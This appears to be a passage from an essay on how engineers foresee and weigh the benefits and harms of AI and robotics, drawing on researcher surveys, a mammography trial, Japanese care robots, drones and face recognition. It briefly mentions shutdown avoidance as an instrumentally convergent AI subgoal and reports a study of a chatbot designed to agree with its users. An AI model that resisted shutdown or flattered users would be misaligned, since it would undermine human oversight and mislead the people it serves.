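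Far fewer than half of those jobs had disappeared by 2026, though Frey and Osborne were estimating what machines could do, not what employers would do, and the second decade of their forecast isn't over. They would not have predicted which workers seem to have suffered first. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab compared workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs that AI already partly does, such as programming and customer service, with people of the same age in less exposed jobs. By June 2026, employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than it would have been if the two groups had kept pace. The evidence is mixed, because an Anthropic study found slower hiring of young people in these jobs but no extra unemployment, and Danish researchers found no effect on earnings or hours. Still, anyone who acted on the early forecasts by retraining young truck drivers as programmers probably didn't help them.

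Hardly anyone predicted that chatbots would draw some users into delusions or leave them emotionally dependent. By 2026 the problem was common enough that people had named it "AI psychosis" and the International AI Safety Report covered it. Antena 3 reports that OpenAI estimates 0.15% of ChatGPT's users are highly attached to it, or 150,000 in every 100 million. The safety report found no clear evidence that chatbots cause mental illness, and vulnerable people may simply use them more.

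In 2024 a team at University College London asked thousands of AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, sorted the 3,718 answers into 50 categories, none of which was about delusions or dependence. The closest category was attributing human traits to AI, at 0.5%. Yet researchers could have foreseen the delusions, because Joseph Weizenbaum had described them in 1976 in one of the best-known books in their field. He wrote that a short exposure to his program ELIZA could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

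Engineers might also have foreseen this harm because companies train chatbots partly on what users prefer. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2026, people preferred the answers of an AI designed to agree with its users, and talking to it made them less willing to resolve their conflicts and more certain that they were right.

Experts have had as much trouble predicting the technology as its effects. The 2021 AI100 panel failed to anticipate ChatGPT, which appeared the following year. Michael Wooldridge, chair of the 2026 panel, asked when he presented its findings in November why insiders in the field had underestimated how much they could achieve by making models larger, according to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026). His panel now thinks this method is running out of good data and becoming too expensive. It also warns that its report will be out of date by the time anyone reads it.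 The International AI Safety Report says it is often difficult, "even for developers", to predict how models acquire new abilities, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

All this supports Nordmann's distrust of detailed stories about the future, but a laboratory can often choose its research priorities without the details. In 2019 OpenAI didn't know when machine-made deception would become a serious problem or who would suffer from it. It could still have paid people to work on ways of proving that a recording is genuine, because knowing the kind of harm was enough to identify useful work. That knowledge would have been a much weaker reason to abandon language models.

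### What AI researchers say they worry about

Surveys of AI researchers appear to contradict one another. Karanam concludes that most researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, while Grace and colleagues found that a large minority put the chance of AI causing an outcome that bad at 10% or more. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found broad agreement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts worried mainly about weapons, cyberattacks and the centralisation of power, and also estimated how likely each risk was to end in catastrophe.

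| Survey | Date | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors of papers at leading AI venues | How likely is advanced AI to lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction? | 38–51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording |
| Karanam | Summer 2024 | 3,718 AI researchers in the UCL survey | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
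| Field | Published January 2025 | 111 AI researchers and engineers | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agreed |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Late 2025 | 272 AI experts | How likely is each of 24 risks to cause a catastrophe within five years? | More than 10% for 18 of the risks |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in the questions asked. A researcher could be counted on both sides without contradicting herself if she thinks there is a 12% chance that AI will wipe out humanity and is almost certain that it will fill the internet with lies. Asked what worries her most, she may well write "fake news" and be counted among the 96.6% who didn't name existential risk. Asked for a probability, she would be counted among the 38–51%.

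The UCL survey shows how large this effect can be, because it also asked about particular concerns. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 77% of respondents were concerned about misinformation and fake news. Only 8.8% of the answers to the open question mentioned it, about a ninth of that share. We can therefore infer very little from the 3.4% for existential risk about how many researchers take extinction seriously, though it does show that few put it first.

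The 2025 study shows a similar gap. Unsafe overreliance on AI ranked eighth out of 24 risks when the experts chose their three greatest concerns, but only 20th when they rated how severe the harm would be. The gap may be partly because experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, whereas all of them could choose any of the 24 as a concern.

The word "catastrophe" also covers very different events. The 2025 study's definition included events that cause more than a million deaths and events that cause more than $100 billion in financial losses. At the 2025 rate, Americans would lose about that much to internet crime in five years, with or without AI. An expert could therefore expect a catastrophe in this sense and still think extinction absurd. In forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, estimates of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 were between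 0.01% and 0.35%.

The experts were also more hopeful than the headline figures suggest. On average, they put the chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe at about 21% if companies and governments carried on as usual, but at 12% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. These estimates are personal beliefs that nobody can check against past cases, but they suggest the experts think safety work reduces the risk.

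None of these samples represents all AI researchers. Field sent his survey to 1,090 people and about 10% replied, and people who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to answer. He also recruited most of his safety researchers through the fellowship where he did the work. Grace and colleagues had a much larger sample and found that most groups responded at similar rates. But they ran their survey before AI agents were in wide use, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They also warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

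Field's other questions help explain what respondents meant by concern. While 78% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". These figures add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. That position is sensible, because someone can think the warnings are exaggerated and still want engineers to check them.

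Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, which is evidence that most researchers don't accept the stalling argument. But the statement combined two complaints, so someone who thinks safety work slows progress but is worthwhile would have had to disagree with it. Respondents from industry, of whom there were only 18, rejected the statement even more firmly than safety researchers did.

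The respondents who worried least also knew least about the theory of AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would share certain subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. Field suggests that safety researchers should start by explaining their basic concepts. That might change some minds, but worry could also lead people to learn the theory, since those who think the danger is silly have little reason to study it.

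The October 2026 poll described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* is more recent but weaker evidence. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online. About 39% wanted frontier AI development to slow down, 16% wanted a temporary halt, and 26% wanted to keep the current pace. Even if the sample were random, the 39% figure would have a margin of error of about nine points. Cybernews also ran the poll only weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation and the industry's calls for a slowdown, so the answers may partly reflect that news.

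### Who should act on a possible harm

The strongest reason for giving engineers this responsibility is that they know things nobody else does, such as which tests the team skipped and which odd result it decided to ignore. A regulator sees the finished product and perhaps a report about it.

The 272 experts largely agreed that responsibility for a risk belongs close to its source. For each risk, they rated the responsibility of seven groups from 1 to 5, considering whether the group should take the lead, whether it had the skills and resources, and how much it contributed to the harm. Developers of general-purpose AI typically scored 4 or 5, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public affected by AI scored 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One expert said developers deserved the highest rating because they choose a model's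 design and default settings. Another compared them to social media platforms, which can do far more about false information than any person who shares it.

These ratings are for organisations, and they don't carry over directly to individual engineers. For example, the engineer who designs the patient-lifting robot's arm has the skill to limit its force, and if she doesn't limit it, perhaps nobody will notice until a patient gets hurt, so she is clearly the right person to deal with that risk. But she doesn't decide whether a hospital leaves one nurse in charge of 30 patients at night. She also has no special insight into whether an elderly man would rather risk a bruise than wait an hour for somebody to lift him.

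Engineers may foresee a harm and still lack the authority to prevent it. On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. They based the warning on damage they had seen on earlier flights. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. Because the engineers had already foreseen the danger, a right to stop the launch might have helped them where better forecasting would not.

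Giving engineers that much authority also creates a problem. Infobae cites a Pew Research Center finding that 56% of AI experts expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts may be right, but if they alone decide which risks are worth taking, they will probably accept some that the people exposed to them would refuse. The 2026 AI100 panel complained that billions of people feel the effects of AI but have had almost no say in its development. It wants societies to decide AI's direction collectively.

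The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest professional society for computer scientists, supports both sides. Under the code, members should evaluate the risks of their systems thoroughly and report any signs of danger. They should also work only in areas where they are competent, and few computer scientists have any training in predicting how a technology will change hospitals or elections. These two duties are easier to reconcile if engineers don't have to settle every question they raise. An engineer can report that a model behaved strangely in a test, or ask what will happen when a teenager talks to a chatbot all night, without a degree in sociology. Others can then help judge how serious the problem is and whether the benefits justify it.

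That division of labour fails if nobody acts on what the engineers report. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that a developer that slows down to make its systems safer bears the cost itself, while the benefits go mostly to other people. The companies that experts hold most responsible therefore have a reason to do too little. Aviation faces the same problem and deals with it through compulsory standards, liability and powerful regulators, most of which are still weak or missing in AI. Until that changes, an engineer's choice of projects matters more than it would in a better-regulated industry, because she can't assume that someone later in the process will catch the harm.

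Whether engineers feel free to raise a possible harm seems to depend on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at frontier companies said that their leaders discussed such dangers openly and encouraged others to do so. Academics said that raising them could make a researcher look like "a bit of a crackpot". One company researcher said that people in universities were afraid of losing funding.

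The sample is small, and it probably leans towards people with strong views on the subject, since Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and recruited ten of the participants through personal connections. Krueger himself wants an indefinite moratorium on frontier AI. Some of the more sceptical participants also suggested that the companies are open because talking about enormously powerful AI helps them impress investors.

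The researchers were split on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments if an AI system crossed them. A precise limit, such as a score on a test, may have little to do with the actual danger, while a vague one is hard to enforce. One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all the researchers favoured some form of transparency, such as requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI.

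Transparency would matter even more if companies stopped releasing their best models. Of the 25 interviewees, 17 expected companies to keep more of the systems that are good at coding or AI research for internal use. Outsiders could not test those systems or see what went wrong with them, so the companies' engineers would often be the only people able to recognise a harm early. But their employers control much of what they can publish. Academics, who have more freedom to speak, would know less about the systems and, if these interviews are typical, would risk their reputations by speculating about them.

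## What putting benefits first does and does not guarantee

The best reason to put benefits first is probably that they are often easier to foresee than harms, because somebody is trying to produce them. An engineer can usually say whom she hopes to help next year, and can later ask them whether her work helped, even if she can't guess how people will misuse it in ten years.

A team that is serious about putting benefits first has to name a need, which gives it users who can complain if the product is useless. It also has to say what would count as success, so outsiders can check the result.

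A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening met all of these conditions. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden, which has too few radiologists. In the trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or the usual one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the software reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% and helped them find 29% more cancers, without more false alarms.

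The researchers then waited two years to see which cancers the screening had missed. Doctors found 82 cancers between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the other group. A difference of 11 could easily be chance, and HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes the result only as evidence that AI-supported screening is no worse on this measure. The trial also compared cancers rather than deaths, and some of the extra cancers might never have made anyone ill. Still, the software saved radiologists' time without missing more cancers, as intended.

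The researchers measured the most likely harm, missed cancers, as carefully as the benefit. Medical trials generally require this, but putting benefits first doesn't.

### Care robots in Japan

Japan's care robots also began with a clear need. About 30% of the population was 65 or older in 2025, and there are too few care workers. The government spent hundreds of millions of dollars on robots that were supposed to help.

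The anthropologist James Wright spent three months with engineers on the largest of these projects and seven months in a care home, where he watched staff try three robots. One of them, Hug, was a real version of the patient-lifting robot. More than 80% of the staff reported back pain, so everyone expected them to welcome it. But Wright told Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, that they rejected Hug perhaps more firmly than the other two. The staff wanted to care for residents with their own hands, and one said the machine moved people "like a piece of luggage".

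The other robots were Paro, which looks like a seal and keeps residents company, and Pepper, a humanoid. All three made extra work for the staff, who had to move, clean, store and update them. Wright found that this took staff away from talking to residents, the more skilled part of the job. The staff did not dislike technology in general. They already kept their records on iPads, and the home later bought robotic vacuum cleaners because nobody wanted to clean the floors.

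Hug may have worked exactly as its designers intended. They had treated lifting as a physical task that hurts people's backs, whereas the staff also saw it as a way of showing respect. Wright says the engineers had very little contact with the people who would use the robots, so a team can apparently identify a need correctly and still misunderstand what would meet it.

Wright studied only one home, and a larger study reached a more positive conclusion. According to Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, the economist Karen Eggleston and her colleagues analysed 2017 survey data from about 860 Japanese nursing homes. Homes that want robots may differ from other homes in many ways, so the economists used the differences in robot subsidies between regions to estimate the robots' effects. They estimated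 that robots made it easier for homes to keep their staff and raised total employment by about 26%. In a related paper, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found that homes with robots restrained residents less often and had fewer cases of pressure ulcers.

These findings don't necessarily contradict Wright's. Lee and colleagues found the strongest link with employment for monitoring robots, such as sensors that alert staff when a resident has fallen. A sensor doesn't come between a care worker and a resident as a lifting machine does. Vogt and König's *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan* (2019) also found that homes were adopting the technology only reluctantly. Homes that chose to buy robots may have benefited on average, even though many homes had good reasons not to buy them.

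The economists' result also may not show that robots ease a national labour shortage. If a home with robots employs 26% more people, some of them may have come from homes without robots, leaving those homes shorter of staff. If the extra workers would otherwise not have worked in care, the robots did ease the shortage. Comparing homes with one another can't easily distinguish these two possibilities.

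### Search and rescue

People may also use the same work for something its makers never promised. In *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts*, Jackson and Scott (2026) argue that computer scientists often make harmful work look good by linking it to hypothetical benefits while saying little about its harms. They call this "sidepromising". Their main example is the robotics researcher who justifies a project by its possible use in search and rescue.

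Jackson and Scott found the phrase "search and rescue" in 155 papers from ICRA, a leading robotics conference, over 20 years, and in about 192 from HRI, a conference on how people and robots interact. 155 is a small number for ICRA, which now publishes well over a thousand papers a year, and some papers mention rescue only in passing. HRI is much smaller but produced more matches, probably because the two databases searched different parts of the papers. Jackson and Scott also didn't count how many of these papers described work that was more likely to serve another purpose, so their figures don't show how common sidepromising is.

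Jackson and Scott's examples are more persuasive. Some robots are clearly for rescue, such as a Japanese machine with a conveyor belt that carries an unconscious person inside it for protection. But much of the research covers only searching, often from the air, and a drone that can find an injured hiker can also find somebody who doesn't want to be found. One collection of images for training rescue drones includes people running and people who seem to be hiding under cars. Jackson and Scott admit that the runners could be fetching help and that a flood could leave somebody under a car, but they think fear of the drones is a more likely explanation.

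They also compare the good and harm that drones have done so far. By one manufacturer's count, drones have helped rescue roughly as many people in total as drone strikes killed in Pakistan in 2010 alone. This comparison is weak evidence about the effects of university research. The manufacturer could count only the rescues it heard about, and the strikes in Pakistan used military aircraft under human control, which relied very little on papers about finding lost hikers.

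A researcher may cite search and rescue in good faith. Dadvar and Habibian (2021), in *Contemporary research trends in response robotics*, found that some research communities treat disaster response only as an application of their work. Someone who studies how robots cross rough ground may want to solve the general problem but still need an example for the introduction, and rescue is the most attractive one. This becomes a problem when readers and funders take the example as a forecast of how people will use the robot.

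Better evidence about scale comes from computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. Trinity College Dublin reports that Abeba Birhane, who directs an AI accountability laboratory there, and her colleagues analysed more than 40,000 papers and patents from four decades. The number of computer vision papers linked to later surveillance patents rose fivefold. Some of the rise must reflect the growth of the field, and many patents never become products. But the researchers also found authors often wrote "object" when they meant people, which makes surveillance hard to notice even for someone who reads the papers.

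A drone project can have a much closer connection to its promised benefit. In Rwanda, the company Zipline delivers blood to hospitals by drone. According to *Facilitators and barriers to blood and blood product accessibility and use*, the 12,733 orders that drones delivered between March 2017 and December 2019 took about 50 minutes on average, including packing, whereas a driver typically needed two hours. Fewer units of blood also expired. The benefit to hospitals is already evident, but someone else could still use a similar aircraft to carry a bomb.

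Dual use can surprise even people whose work has an obvious benefit. Fabio Urbina and his colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used AI to look for new medicines. When the organisers of an arms control conference asked how somebody might misuse such technology, the team found that its software could propose highly toxic molecules, including a known chemical weapon. The team made none of these molecules. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes them as writing that "the thought had never previously struck us", although they had used computers to improve health for decades.

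Urbina and his colleagues had a real need to meet, the right skills and no wish to harm anyone, so they followed the benefit-first stance about as well as anyone could. They discovered the danger because somebody outside the company asked about it, and they said nobody had trained them to consider misuse. They demonstrated only part of the danger, since a computer can suggest a poison that nobody is able to make or use. That was still enough for them to recommend changes in how their field shares its software.

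### Who gains and who loses

Some people may be worse off even if a technology delivers its benefit and nobody misuses it. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, an earlier version of the nursing-home study, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021) reported that robots reduced the monthly wages of regular nurses, which they thought was consistent with a lighter burden of care. If the nurses worked fewer night shifts, for example, some may have welcomed the change, but others may have needed the money. The homes gained staff and the residents probably got better care, but all the growth in employment was among staff on flexible contracts, many of them part-time.

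The difference can be much larger when the people who suffer aren't customers. Companies sell face recognition to people who want to unlock a phone or to police who want to identify a suspect. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) contrasts researchers' claims that the technology is convenient and close to human accuracy with the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, which resulted from a face-recognition error. The arrest traumatised him and his family. He had not chosen to use the software, and he benefits little from its convenience to other people.

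Averages can hide this kind of harm. A system might be right 99% of the time for 95 people in every 100 but only 60% of the time for the other five. Its overall accuracy would be (0.95 × 99%) + (0.05 × 60%), or about 97%. An engineer could truthfully report that the system is excellent even though it fails two times in five for a small group.

Making the system equally accurate for everyone would fix that problem, but it might not help the people who bear the harm. Jackson and Scott point out that better face recognition is also a better tool for police in neighbourhoods they already watch too closely. Police would be less likely to jail an innocent man overnight, but they could more easily follow him to a protest. Whether the improvement is good for him depends on how the police use it, which an engineer can't learn from an accuracy test.

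A project with a large total benefit can still be unfair, so adding up gains and losses doesn't settle whether it should go ahead. Engineers can ask early on who is likely to lose, and whether the people who gain could compensate them or change the design.

### What researchers write about benefits

The benefit-first stance also assumes that researchers think about benefits. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, using 100 of the most highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and recorded how the authors justified their work.

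| How the authors connected their work to a need in society | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| They mentioned no such need | 68% |
| They named a need but did not justify the connection | 17% |
| They partly justified the connection | 11% |
| They justified it rigorously | 4% |

Only one paper discussed possible harms and one more mentioned them. The other 98% did neither. Even the papers about recognising people in images or swapping faces in videos ignored the well-known dangers. 96% of the papers emphasised performance, usually a better score on a standard test. The scores normally gave every prediction equal weight, as in the invented example above, and none of the authors discussed that choice.

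These judgements involve some interpretation, but pairs of researchers who read the same papers agreed fairly well. The choice of papers is a bigger limitation. Highly cited papers are often about general methods, and it would be unreasonable to expect a proof about how neural networks learn to state a social purpose. All the papers also predate the NeurIPS requirement that authors write about the impact of their work. The results are therefore good evidence of what the field rewarded up to 2019, but they may understate how much researchers think about harm now.

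The field's best-known papers are still awkward evidence for both sides. Someone who believes that worry about harm diverts researchers from useful work would expect these papers to contain a lot of that worry, but they contained almost none. Most of their authors weren't putting benefits first either, at least in print. They were solving technical problems that other researchers cared about. A serious benefit-first rule, requiring researchers to name a need and explain how each project would help, would have changed most of these papers.

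The rule would also have needed a way to test the explanations. Kou and colleagues observe that researchers mostly treat a good test score as sufficient evidence for claims about society. For more than 30 years, one conference on innovative applications of AI has asked for measurable benefits from systems in actual use. A higher standard is therefore possible, but Kou and colleagues say it remains outside the mainstream.

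### Counting benefit and harm together

If researchers write down the benefit and leave out the harm, they may choose the wrong project even when they are right about the benefit. Suppose a laboratory can afford one of three projects and can estimate how many lives each would save and how many deaths it would cause in a year.

| Project | Lives saved | Expected lives lost | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
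| A | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A laboratory that looks only at benefits picks A and saves two lives a year, while one that looks only at harms picks C and saves five. A laboratory that counts both picks B and saves six.

The cautious laboratory does better here than the one that ignores harm, but if C saved only one life, choosing it would be worse than choosing A. Under a rule of least harm, even a project that did nothing would rank equal to C, since neither would hurt anybody.

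Engineers are bad at predicting the details of harm, but a rough estimate is enough for some choices. A would beat B only if it caused fewer than four deaths, so the laboratory could have estimated A's harm at twice its true level and still been right to reject it. The choice between B and C is more sensitive to error, because B stops being the better option if it causes more than two deaths. Leaving the harm column blank, however, has the same effect as entering zero.

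Dual use makes it easy to leave out the harms. A team knows its own purpose and has to describe it to get a grant, but the harm depends on what strangers will do later. Jackson and Scott point out that researchers need money from funders that may have military or commercial aims, and also the approval of colleagues who want to see moral progress. A hopeful application satisfies both groups. Few applicants want to explain how somebody could misuse the result, so the people who know a technology best have little reason to predict its misuse.

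Dual use also tends to make the most beneficial projects the most harmful. A drone that recognises people from twice as far away is better at finding both lost hikers and people in hiding. Improvements like this raise the values in the first two columns of the table together, so a laboratory that always picks the largest benefit will often pick a large harm too. This doesn't happen with every technology. Reading mammograms more accurately doesn't seem to help anyone hurt people, which is partly why the Swedish trial is so easy to approve of.

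### Fixing harms after release

People who put benefits first could reasonably reply that the table leaves out engineers' ability to find and fix whatever causes project A's eight deaths a year. Suppose that each project runs for ten years, and that its makers could end the harm after one year without losing any of the benefit. A would then save 100 lives and cause eight deaths, for a net 92 lives saved. B would save a net 69 and C would save 50. A remains the best choice if A and B take equally long to fix and that time is less than about four years. If nobody ever fixes the harms, A saves a net 20 lives over the decade and B saves 60.

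The reply is therefore right in some cases, and quite possibly in most ordinary engineering. It holds only when people can see the harm and undo it, and when those harmed can object.

Hug, the lifting robot, met all three conditions. The staff could see what was wrong with it, go back to lifting residents by hand, and refuse to use it. Some very frail residents may not have been able to complain, but the staff objected partly on their behalf. Trying Hug in a few homes was a reasonable way to learn whether people wanted it, and a long ethical review beforehand might not have predicted the remark about luggage. Although deaths can't be undone, driverless cars also meet the conditions fairly well, because crashes are hard to hide and a company can take its cars off the road.

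Surveillance often fails the first condition. If software ranks a job applicant lower because of something it found in her photographs, she probably just thinks she was unlucky. The company doesn't hear from her, and it may take the lack of complaints as a sign that the software works.

AI that makes fake images fails mainly on the second condition. Victims of fake pornography can often see what somebody has done to them, and they object. But anyone can download the models that make the pictures, and no company can recall all the copies. Jackson and Scott add that the researchers who introduced one early method for generating images said nothing about its effects on society. A later team mentioned the danger to women but said it was unclear how much its own method added to that danger. Both omissions are understandable if each team saw its contribution as small, but together they left nobody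 feeling responsible for correcting the harm.

The third condition depends partly on how much power the affected people have. Williams was able to sue over his arrest. In 2024, more than four years after the arrest, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a face-recognition match alone. People did correct a harm after the technology was released, but it took a lawsuit and changed the rules in only one city. Villagers who live under foreign drones have no court to go to, and people who haven't been born can't object.

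Engineers can sometimes make these conditions true. Urbina and his colleagues recommended that people in their field offer models through an online interface and give out code and data only on request. A company that does this can watch for misuse and cut off a user, which it can't do once it has published everything. However, outside scientists then find it harder to check the work, and poorer laboratories may lose access. These drawbacks seem acceptable for software that can design poisons, but much less so for software that reads mammograms.

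The reply also barely addresses how researchers choose their next project. Kou and colleagues argue that most efforts to hold people accountable for AI focus on the companies that build and sell it. Researchers usually face no consequences when a benefit they promised fails to appear, and others can go on citing the promise. A company may fix its product while the laboratory that developed the method keeps making the same claims for its next method.

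### Checking whether promises came true

Jackson and Scott propose several remedies, most of which nobody has tried in full. The most useful is probably the "outcome review", a paper in which researchers revisit old promises and find out what happened.

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) examined 101 articles from 1979 to 1983 that contained a clear promise of a new way to treat or prevent disease. By October 2002, 27 of the promises had led to a randomised trial, and 19 to a trial with a favourable result. Five had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors widely used only one of those treatments.

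A similar study of robotics could count how many of the robots in papers that mention search and rescue were ever used in one. It would fill the main gap in Jackson and Scott's own evidence and help funders judge how far to discount the next promise. If only one promise in 20 comes true, a promise to save 100 lives a year has an expected benefit of about five lives a year, before considering any harms. The reviewers would also have to look for harmful uses, which is harder because armies and police forces don't usually publish lists of the papers they relied on.

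Under another proposal, an author who writes that a robot will be useful for search and rescue would have eight years to add a citation showing that it was. Otherwise the publisher would delete the claim or add a sentence saying that it hadn't come true. Adding a sentence is much better, because later readers need to know what the author promised. Eight years may be too short. In the medical study, ideas that hadn't reached a published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to do so later, so a deadline in that range seems more reasonable. Even then, the author could cite a single demonstration in a car park that helped no one in a disaster.

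Jackson and Scott also want reviewers to stop accepting hypothetical benefits without question and to consider likely harms when they judge a paper. This would be easy to try, since NeurIPS already asks authors to think about misuse and errors. But the discussion of harms could easily become a routine paragraph, and reviewers who are experts in robot arms may be no better than the authors at predicting what an army will buy. Asking for evidence that a promised user wants the robot would be a more manageable first step. It might have revealed the objections to Hug before anyone built it.

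Jackson and Scott's idea for detecting government misuse is less convincing. American authors would attach freedom of information requests to their papers, and the publisher would send them to government agencies every year. This might turn up an ordinary police contract. But the law lets agencies withhold classified information, so the requests would be least likely to reveal the military uses that most worry Jackson and Scott. They also wouldn't reach private companies or foreign governments. A public list of abuses connected to each technology could include those cases, if somebody checked the entries.

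They have more hope for researchers who act together. In 2020 a campaign called No Justice, No Robots persuaded more than 100 roboticists to refuse to work with American police. A single researcher who turns down police money may lose it to a colleague, whereas a large group can make some work hard to staff. But a pledge can rule out helpful projects, such as a police robot that disposes of bombs, along with harmful ones.

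Most of these remedies also come late, because a laboratory has usually finished the work by the time it submits a paper. Funders could act earlier by asking grant applicants to estimate both benefit and harm, and by checking how the applicants' previous promises turned out, which would give researchers a reason to promise less. But funders might come to prefer small, safe projects with quick results. A funder that had checked the 101 medical promises after three years would probably have counted nearly all of them as failures, including the one that doctors eventually used widely.
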